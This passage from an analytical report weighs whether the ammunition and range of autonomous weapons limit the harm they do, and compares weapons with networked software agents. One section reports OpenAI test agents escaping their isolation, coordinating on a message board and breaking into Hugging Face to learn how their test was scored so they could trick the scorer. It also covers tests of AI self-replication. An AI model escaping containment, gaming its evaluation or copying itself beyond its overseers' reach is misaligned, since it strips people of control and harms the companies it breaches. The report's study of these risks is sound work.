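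Much less is known about China's drone swarms. In December 2025, China first flew the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release many small ones. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones that could divide tasks among themselves. The report is weak evidence of how well such drones would coordinate under jamming, and outsiders have no combat record to compare it with.

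### When the fault lies in the supply of targets

Weapons that all receive their targets from the same source can together exceed their individual limits, even if they are not linked to one another. If the source contains an error, any aircraft, ship or missile battery that receives the wrong target can attack it while working perfectly. The harm is then limited by the ammunition of the whole force and the range of its longest-range weapon, and the error can last as long as the war.

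The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows the scale on which such a source can operate. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for intelligence and command. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, since people decide on the strikes. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and an analyst who spent half an hour checking each one would have needed 500 hours.

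Nobody has published the share of those targets that were wrong. If it was 1%, an invented figure, there would have been about ten wrong targets on the first day and 130 in the month. Limits on each weapon's fuel or ammunition would not have reduced either number, because the force would have used another weapon.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, says two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed 150 to 175 people, including at least 123 children.

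The causes remain in dispute. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and overreliance on Maven, according to International Business Times UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). Erfan also lists staff cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians, and attributes the account to a Bloomberg investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. O'Connor cites former officials who believe that AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

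The Pentagon could settle much of this, but as of late November it had not released the findings of its investigation. It began the investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

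Iran has also accused the United States of using Anthropic's Claude model in the campaign, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

These reports do not establish that any software malfunctioned, since an out-of-date record can also lead careful people with paper maps to the same building. There is also no evidence that the same mistake spread from Minab to other sites. If Erfan's account of the weapons is right, each missile carried one warhead, flew within its range and was destroyed on impact, so all its physical limits held. More than 150 people still died, because those limits did nothing to correct the choice of target.

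Fink and Westlake expect the same problem with swarms. They warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable information and may "accelerate the consequences". They want NATO to set standards for how recent, accurate and well checked intelligence must be before commanders give it to autonomous systems. Such standards would limit harm before launch, when commanders can still easily remove a target from the list.

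### Conditions that raise the limits or make them irrelevant

A network raises the limits on a single failure if at least one of these conditions is met:

- Members attack targets that another member has reported, without a check that could detect the error.
- Armed members take over attacks from members that have run out of ammunition.
- Machines reload or refuel the weapons without an inspection by a person.
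- Members accept new maps, targets or software during a mission.
- The order to stop can fail to reach some members, and their permission to fire does not expire.

Even then, the swarm's total ammunition may be low enough to protect people. That total stops mattering in practice when something else limits the harm, such as the number of targets within reach. If 50 drones carry 200 missiles and only 20 false targets are within reach, the drones can hit all 20 and have 180 missiles left, so halving their ammunition would save nobody.

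Speed can have the same result. If each of the 50 drones fires one missile a minute at a wrong target, the swarm uses all 200 missiles in four minutes, so an operator who needs five minutes to understand the failure cannot prevent any of the attacks.

Automated resupply makes the physical limits useless in practice if the depot can supply the weapons for longer than people would take to stop them anyway. A faulty source of targets does the same if the force has more weapons than there are wrong targets, as a large military usually does. In both cases, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices the error. By contrast, a swarm of 25 single-use drones with no resupply can make at most 25 wrong attacks, however far an error spreads among its members.

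## Does a limit on shots also limit the harm?

Ammunition, endurance and range limit the number of attacks (*N* in the damage potential formula), but they do very little to limit the harm per attack (*h*). That harm depends partly on the warhead but often far more on what it hits, so twenty-five wrong attacks by a swarm could kill nobody or thousands of people.

### One or two missiles, hundreds of deaths

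The clearest evidence comes from airliners that air-defence crews shot down by mistake. These cases show how much harm one or two missiles can do when fired at the wrong target, although the decisions were made by people rather than by a malfunctioning autonomous weapon.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry concluded that stress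 and a fixation on the attack they expected may have led them to misread their data.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 leaving Tehran for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran's accident investigators reported in March 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so the departing airliner looked like a target approaching the capital. They said the operator tried to report the target, got no answer and fired without permission. Ukraine and Canada rejected this account as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it blamed Iran's authorities for recklessness.

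One missile can kill hundreds of people. In 2014, a Buk missile killed all 298 people on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. A Dutch court thought it likely that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft.

| Incident | Ammunition fired | Deaths | Who or what chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 2 missiles | 290 | The ship's captain |
| Lohatla, 2007 | 15–20 shells, by the official account | 9 | Nobody, the gun swung out of position |
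| MH17, 2014 | 1 missile | 298 | People at the launcher |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 2 missiles | 176 | The launcher's operator |

The Tor-M1 launcher that hit flight 752 carries eight missiles. A smaller magazine would not have saved anyone unless it had held fewer than two. Each missile's warhead weighs only about 15 kilograms, roughly twice as much as the Mini Harpy's.

The lowest limit a designer can set on a weapon's ammunition is one round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 out of every 1,000 wrong attacks kill one person each and the other destroys an airliner with 200 people on board. The average is about 1.2 deaths per attack. Cutting a drone's load from four missiles to one lowers the expected deaths from about 4.8 to 1.2 if it fires everything it has, but the one missile could still kill 200 people.

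### How the target sets the harm

A small warhead can do a lot of harm if it releases energy or poison already in the target, or if it explodes where many people are close together. Suppose a warhead can kill anyone within five metres, an area of about 79 square metres. On a quiet street with one person per 100 square metres, it would kill one person or nobody. In a packed crowd with two people per square metre, about 160 people would be within its reach, though those nearest the explosion would shield some of the others.

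A weapon only has to damage an airliner enough to make it crash. At a chemical plant, the leak after an explosion may do more harm than the explosion itself. The 1984 accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, involved no weapon, but it released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas and killed thousands of people. A weapon that ruptured a tank of similar chemicals upwind of a city could cause the same kind of disaster with one hit.

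Warhead size does little to limit the harm at an airport, but it does limit the harm at a dam, because dams are harder to break. In May 1943, British bombers dropped five bombs at the Möhne dam in Germany, each with about three tonnes of explosive, and the flood killed well over 1,000 people. A seven-kilogram warhead could not breach a dam like that, although it might damage the gates or the equipment that controls them.

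The harm from an attack on nuclear forces can depend mostly on how a government interprets the attack. A drone that destroyed an empty early-warning radar might kill nobody directly, but the radar's owners might mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack, a risk that nobody can determine from the drone's data sheet.

Designers can lower *h* by choosing a smaller warhead or an aircraft that cannot reach the cruising altitude of airliners. Operators can lower it by choosing where to launch. A weapon that targets ships in an empty stretch of sea could cause a disaster in far fewer ways than one that targets lorries in a city, even if both carry the same number of warheads.

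### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage. They believe operators sent the drone to the gas station and its software then chose what to hit there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

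Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence that the drone was autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted. Experts could therefore see the terrain images it used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object it would attack.

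DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can fly to programmed coordinates with much older technology. The targeting code is much better evidence, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on Ukraine's account of what it does, and Ukraine is at war with the drone's makers. The reporters saw Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two drones from the attack, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

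Russia meant to attack the gas station. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit gas stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. But this drone failed to get around an apartment building, accidentally hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering. Nothing in this account suggests that the drone mistook one kind of object for another, so the case is not a good example of a weapon attacking targets that its operators would have rejected.

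The ammunition limit held, since the drone could explode only once. But it was reportedly looking for propane tanks, which can add a fire or a second explosion. If so, its makers had trained it to find targets that could make a single shot more harmful.

### When the other side fires back

So far, *h* has covered only direct harm. If the victim's side retaliates with its own weapons, the first weapon's magazine no longer limits the total harm.

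Retaliatory attacks can multiply the way errors spread through a swarm. If each attack provokes 1.5 others on average, the two sides will have made about 171 attacks after ten rounds of retaliation. If governments take a day to decide on each response, the ten rounds take ten days and give them ten chances to stop. If software decides and strikes within ten seconds, the ten rounds take less than two minutes.

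Scharre calls this danger a "flash war". He argued in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that commanders who hand decisions to fast machines could lose control of a conflict after an accident. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the fullest version of the argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Faster weapons win, so each military has a reason to remove the delay that a person causes. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal decisions only where people could not react in time. He conceded that it might have to think again if a rival delegated more.
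2. In a severe crisis, rival swarms may operate close together. Each side's software has a split second to react to signs of attack, and it may have to fire or lose its weapons.
3. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a plain malfunction could make one swarm fire.
4. The other swarm detects a real attack and replies, and the exchange grows.
5. Nobody can test this beforehand, because rivals do not let each other's software take part in their exercises.

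This can happen after the first shot even if neither side's software is defective. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from Amazon in 2011, where two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to turn $100 into $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. Each program's rule made sense on its own. The sellers had weeks to notice, and nobody bought the book.

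They do not claim that swarms would always escalate. The mechanism requires both sides to have such weapons, because it depends on one machine responding to another.

### The 2010 crash and the missing trading halt

The usual model for a flash war is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, in which American share indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour. US regulators found that one very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, had triggered the fall, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Losses reached almost $1 trillion at the lowest point. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that later research found the programs did not cause the crash, though they are widely thought to have made it worse. The argument about flash wars requires only this worsening effect, because autonomous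 weapons could turn a small clash into a large one without having started it.

That afternoon, the Chicago exchange where the selling had begun automatically paused trading in the affected contracts for five seconds, and prices started to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators also introduced "circuit breakers", which automatically halt trading in individual stocks whose prices move too fast.

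War has no equivalent of a trading halt. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. No authority has that power over two hostile states, as Altmann and Sauer point out. A halt also applies to all traders equally, whereas an army that stops firing before its enemy does may lose. Market rules can define a dangerous price movement as a percentage, but two enemies would struggle to agree on how many missiles are too many. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

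Rival governments could agree in advance on a partial substitute, such as keeping their swarms a certain distance apart or setting up a direct line between commanders, like the Moscow–Washington hotline that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a call takes minutes, so the line would help more between rounds of fighting than during them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on war seemed appealing but that he did not know how to impose one in practice.

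### How well the replies answer the argument

Many accidents and stray weapons have not led to war. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake, and the United States accepted an apology and compensation. Iran did not start an open war with the United States over the loss of flight 655, and within weeks it had accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. NATO countries have treated stray Ukrainian drones as accidents.

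This record is good evidence that one faulty weapon is unlikely to start a war today. But in all these cases people decided how to respond, and most of them had hours or days to do it. The cases show that governments can hold back, but they give very little evidence of how software with permission to return fire would act.

Leaders can also investigate before they respond. In the best-known example, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve many more than five, and he knew the system was new. Ground radars detected no missiles. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction, although he later put the odds at about even. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre uses the case to show what a person can add, since an automated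 system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

Petrov had minutes to decide, and Altmann and Sauer attribute the safe outcome of such alarms partly to the long flight times of Cold War weapons, which ranged from 10 minutes to several hours. But time to investigate helps only if leaders want to use it. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene soon expressed doubts and recommended a full review, but within a day American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam.

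*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, deals mainly with nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees little reason for commanders to hand over decisions that could start a nuclear war to machines, because commanders want weapons that work and that they control. Automation could even give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis of the warning from ten minutes to one, they have 29 minutes instead of 20. Horowitz concedes that there are logical arguments on both sides and hardly any evidence to choose between them. He expects states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to be the most tempted to automate.

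His reasoning is persuasive for nuclear launch decisions but weaker for swarms and ship defences, where speed has a greater military benefit and a single mistake seems more tolerable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) connects the two cases by warning that a country that fears losing a fast conventional war may feel pressure to use nuclear weapons sooner. It also accepts that autonomous systems might provide more time.

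*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American military research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about such weapons in general overlook how militaries use force. Each weapon is part of a larger process that includes people who decide where to send it and under what rules it may fire. If those rules let a swarm defend itself but not pursue or strike back at a distance, an accidental clash may stay small. Scharre doubts whether software can follow the kind of order that soldiers get in a crisis, such as to defend themselves without starting a war.

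No flash war has ever happened, but there has been almost no opportunity for one, because rival autonomous swarms have not yet faced each other in a crisis. Even 30 such crises without a disaster would be consistent with a risk of up to about 10% in each. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that large-scale machine-speed warfare might be several decades away. High-frequency trading also spread for years before the 2010 crash.

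Distance slows an exchange between physical weapons, which has no parallel in share trading. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover one kilometre and 33 minutes to cover 100. Rival swarms a few hundred metres apart could fight before anyone understood what was happening. If they were 100 kilometres apart, commanders would have time to call each other, unless the weapons were fast missiles, which can cover that distance in less than two minutes.

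The physical limits also apply to the fast part of a flash war. If each side has 500 single-use drones in the area, the two swarms can make at most 1,000 attacks in total. After that, people have to order in more forces, unless they have already given other weapons permission to respond on their own. Commanders therefore make the decisive choice before the crisis starts, when they decide how many weapons have that permission. However, a government that mistook the battle for the start of an invasion could still decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and a single warhead can have the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT.

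## Are networked software agents less limited than weapons?

People who claim that a faulty weapon can do only limited harm usually also claim that a faulty software agent on a network has no such limit. A software agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The table compares a faulty agent with a faulty autonomous weapon that only people can resupply.

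| Point | Weapon | Networked software agent | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | A factory has to build it | Almost nothing, if a suitable computer is available | Software |
| Reach | Its range | Any computer it can connect to and break into | Software |
| Time before discovery | People near an attack notice at once | Days to years | Software |
| New resources | None | Computers, passwords and data that it takes over | Software |
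| Ease of stopping | Hard in flight, but it soon stops by itself | Easy while one owner controls every copy, hard afterwards | Depends on where the copies are |
| Undoing the harm | Impossible if people die | Often possible if backups survive | Weapon |

### The case that software is less limited

An army has to buy each additional drone, but a program can copy itself as fast as it can send a file. Sending a 20-gigabyte AI model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take under three minutes. If every copy made one more each day and none failed, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten days and more than a million after 20.

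AI agents have become much better at copying themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that their success rate in tests by Palisade Research, an American safety group, rose from 6% to 81% in a year. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, into an isolated test network. The worm was controlled by an AI model that needed only one graphics processor. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies could keep trying, whereas a loitering munition gets only one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

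Distance hardly limits software. NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. Intrusions can also go unnoticed for years. In Volt Typhoon, a campaign that the US government attributes to China, hackers had access to critical American infrastructure for at least five years, according to the same paper. Late discovery is worse with software than with a drone, because the drone's fuel runs out even if nobody has noticed the fault.

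A software agent that breaks into a computer may be able to use its processor, stored passwords and connections to other machines, whereas a drone that hits a fuel depot gains no fuel. No weapon in service can copy its own hardware, but an agent with the right abilities could copy itself to other computers. *RepliBench*, a set of 201 test tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (Black, Stickland and colleagues), divides those abilities into four: obtaining resources, copying out the file that contains the agent's model, getting that model running on new computers, and remaining on them.

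### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could redact non-public information. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded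 that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. The investigators' account is better supported because Hugging Face had no access to that reasoning.

The attack was fast. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

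Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know for about a week that they were responsible. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but decided that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the passwords and digital keys that gave the agents access. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents began reaching the internet the next day. Assuming that people will stop a system once they see it fail is therefore no safer for software than for a reusable drone.

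The harm was small compared with the access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. In a later timeline, it reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI reported that agents also downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts on a few other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but nobody was hurt.

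The agents' narrow aim probably did more to keep the harm small than any limit on what they could do. With the same access and a different aim, they might have deleted data or altered software that many other companies use. Forlini warns that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could have more serious consequences.

However, the incident is weak evidence that software can multiply without limit. The 700 attackers were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched for its tests, not copies that one agent had made of itself, and they were running on computers OpenAI paid for.

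### What a software agent needs to keep going

A computing budget can limit a software agent's endurance, much as fuel limits a weapon's. Each agent in OpenAI's tests had such a budget, and by the morning of 12 July many of the runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. They give this as one reason why activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But according to Forlini, OpenAI had set some of the budgets far above what its customers get. A developer can raise this limit as easily as a drone designer can fit a bigger battery, and probably more cheaply.

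An agent's owner can also withdraw what it needs while it is running, which is rarely possible with a missile in flight. OpenAI did so in stages:

| Date in July | What OpenAI withdrew |
|---|---|
| 20 | The hacking test, most network access for this kind of research, and administrator accounts that the agents had created |
| 23 | All known work by the model family that had led the attack, and access to the files containing those models |
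| 25 | All training and use of the main model and of others derived from it |
| 29 | One more version from the same family, which had still been running |

OpenAI (2026) also encrypted the main model. The measures seem to have worked, but OpenAI took nine days to find the last version, even though it owned the computers and had a strong reason to search them. If an agent had copied itself to computers belonging to hundreds of strangers, nobody would have had a list of places to look. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that turning off one infected computer would not be enough then.

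Experts disagree about how close this is. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers and that nobody could then shut it down. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replies that Palisade's test targets were "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less alarming. The break-in at Hugging Face gives each of them some support, because the agents got deep into a real company's network but monitoring caught them within days. The break-in does not show whether they could have set up working copies of a large model there unnoticed.

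Computing power also limits the number of copies. Suppose a worm can break into a million computers, but only 1% of them have a processor that can run its AI model. It can then have at most 10,000 working copies, however long it spreads. A larger model might be better at breaking in, but fewer computers could run it. NotPetya could run on ordinary office computers because it didn't need an AI model.

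The harm a software agent can do is therefore limited to the number of computers it can reach, break into and run on, multiplied by the harm it can do from each. Unlike a magazine's capacity, the number of computers is not listed on a data sheet, and it changes whenever someone discovers or fixes a security flaw.

### Data can come back

Harm from a software agent is also easier to undo than harm from a weapon. Nothing could bring back the 290 people killed on Iran Air flight 655, but if an agent wipes a company's files on Monday and there is a clean backup from Sunday, the company loses a day's work and the time it takes to restore the files.

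Recovery can depend on luck. NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that the shipping company Maersk needed to rebuild its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server there before the attack. Some digital harm is permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a patient may die while a hospital's computers are down.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* measures the time between when people can see an action and when it becomes irreversible. The score is 0 if the two moments coincide and 1 if they are hours or more apart. Volt Typhoon scores 0.7 and Stuxnet 0.35, though the paper calls its scores illustrative. By the same rule, a missile with no abort command would score 0, because people would first see the mistake at launch, when they could no longer stop the missile.

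### The limits inside Stuxnet

Engineers can build limits into software, as they can into weapons. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, describe several restrictions in its code:

- A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.
- The worm would not infect any computer after 24 June 2012.
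- It sabotaged only a particular type of industrial control system.

By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had nevertheless infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries. This count left out computers that could not connect to the worm's control servers, so the real total was probably higher. Falliere and colleagues traced 12,000 of the infections to ten initial ones at five organisations.

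The USB restriction worked as designed but could not keep the total low. If every copy infects three computers, there are 3 new infections in the first generation, 9 in the second and 27 in the third, and the running total passes 100,000 in the eleventh. A magazine with three rounds limits the total to three, because a round can't produce more rounds. The designers could have programmed each copy to record its generation and stopped the spread after the fourth, which would have capped this chain at 120 infections. But Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where the limit of three did not apply, and one infected computer could infect several USB sticks.

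Stuxnet's end date came too late to prevent much of the spread. The worm went undiscovered for at least a year, and the count of 100,000 infected computers dates from 21 months before the end date. An end date also applies to only one version. The makers designed an earlier version to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, but its successor had already infected its first known computer on 23 June.

The check for the right control system protected people best. The worm sabotaged nothing on computers without that system, so most infections did little harm, though the check did not reduce their number. In the damage potential formula, *N* was enormous but *h* was close to zero nearly everywhere. NotPetya had no comparable check and destroyed data wherever it spread.

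These limits were all software, so a mistake in the code could have disabled them. This happened with the Morris worm, an experiment that a graduate student released in 1988. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. The student had set that rate far too high, so copies piled up until they overloaded the machines, and the worm disrupted thousands of computers. Schneier on Security compares it with the OpenAI incident because both were experiments that escaped.

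### When a software agent can command weapons

The comparison so far applies only when software agents and weapons are separate. An agent that can give orders to weapons has the reach of software and can kill as quickly as a weapon.

A faulty agent that controls 50 drones with four missiles each can cause up to 200 wrong attacks, as in a swarm. If it gains access to the control systems of nine more units of the same size, the limit rises to 2,000. Each drone's own limits still apply, but the number of drones is no longer fixed at launch and can grow, as the OpenAI agents' access to Hugging Face's machines did.

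Kott and colleagues propose physically separating the agent from the weapon's lethal parts, which a person or a simpler mechanism would control. This separation has to be complete. Stuxnet's makers designed it to reach control computers that had no internet connection, and it did so partly on USB sticks. Malware could reach a weapon the same way if the weapon receives maps or software updates from a memory card. Physical separation also can't protect against false information. If the person with the firing switch sees only information that the agent has prepared, the agent may be able to mislead them into firing without having access to the switch.

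The comparison also fails when a weapon is itself a computer on a network. An intruder who takes control of it gets only its remaining ammunition, but can aim the weapon at an airliner or a chemical plant, whereas a malfunctioning weapon hits whatever it mistakes for a target. The number of attacks stays the same, but each may do far more harm. Removing the network link closes one way in but also takes away the operator's means of stopping the weapon.

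Software can do physical damage without a weapon. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges by making them run at the wrong speeds. As with a small warhead that hits a chemical tank, the energy for the damage was already in the target. An agent with access to a power grid or a chemical plant could therefore cause deaths without ammunition.

### Which has the worse worst case?

At worst, networked software can do more harm than a single conventional weapon. One failure can spread to many countries, last for months and affect systems on which millions of people depend, and it doesn't stop when a supply of ammunition runs out. But this ranking is a judgement about what could happen. A ranking by deaths so far would put weapons first, because no computer worm is known to have killed as many people as the one missile that hit flight MH17. A nuclear-armed weapon would also rank above networked software, and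 a large fleet of armed drones with a shared fault might too.

Weapons do irreversible harm faster than software agents. A missile can kill hundreds of people within seconds of reaching the wrong target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hours to gain wide access, and most of what they did there could be repaired.

New evidence could change this ranking. The worst case for software would look smaller if realistic tests repeatedly showed that ordinary monitoring stops AI agents from setting up lasting copies, or if the owners of large computing centres showed in drills that they can find and stop every copy within hours. The best test would use defended networks whose staff did not know about it. The worst case for weapons would look larger if armies introduced automatic reloading or let thousands of drones attack without human approval.

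The gap in speed would narrow if a software failure shut down hospitals or a power grid and killed many people within minutes. It would also narrow if autonomous weapons had abort systems that worked under jamming, because people could then stop a mistaken attack before it became irreversible.

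## What limits do militaries and governments require?

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Testing mainly lowers the probability. The directive tries to limit the consequences partly by restricting when and where a weapon may attack.

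### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023) concludes from the new wording that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

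The rule covers only engagements. A loitering munition that reaches its time limit must abandon its attack, but the directive does not specify whether it should then land, crash in an empty field or destroy itself. Treaties are more specific about some mines and submunitions.

"Minimise" is also a looser standard than it sounds. The directive defines it as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure for that level. The directive is stricter about enemy interference, counting jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure and requiring tests against an adversary who takes realistic countermeasures. A geofence that relied on satellite signals alone would probably have trouble passing such a test.

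Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Read literally, the rule on time and area still applies to exempted weapons and those granted a waiver, because it is in a different paragraph. But no senior official outside the normal purchasing process has to check whether those weapons comply.

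Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit its use of waivers, and notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a legislative provision for notifying Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The public knows little about how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about specific weapons.

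### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not mention limits on time or area.

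In late July, Tan (2026) was still discussing what the update should change, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest public version, though the Pentagon may already have a newer one.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) said the existing directive ensures geographic limits and the ability to terminate an attack, among other things. According to DefenseScoop, he also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, because the country where it happened might then restrict American bases or flights.

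Congress may write some of these safeguards into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Under the draft:

- human operators must be able to supervise a weapon and end its attack
- the weapon must have a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control
- the military must keep records of how the weapon selected its targets
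- the Pentagon must collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

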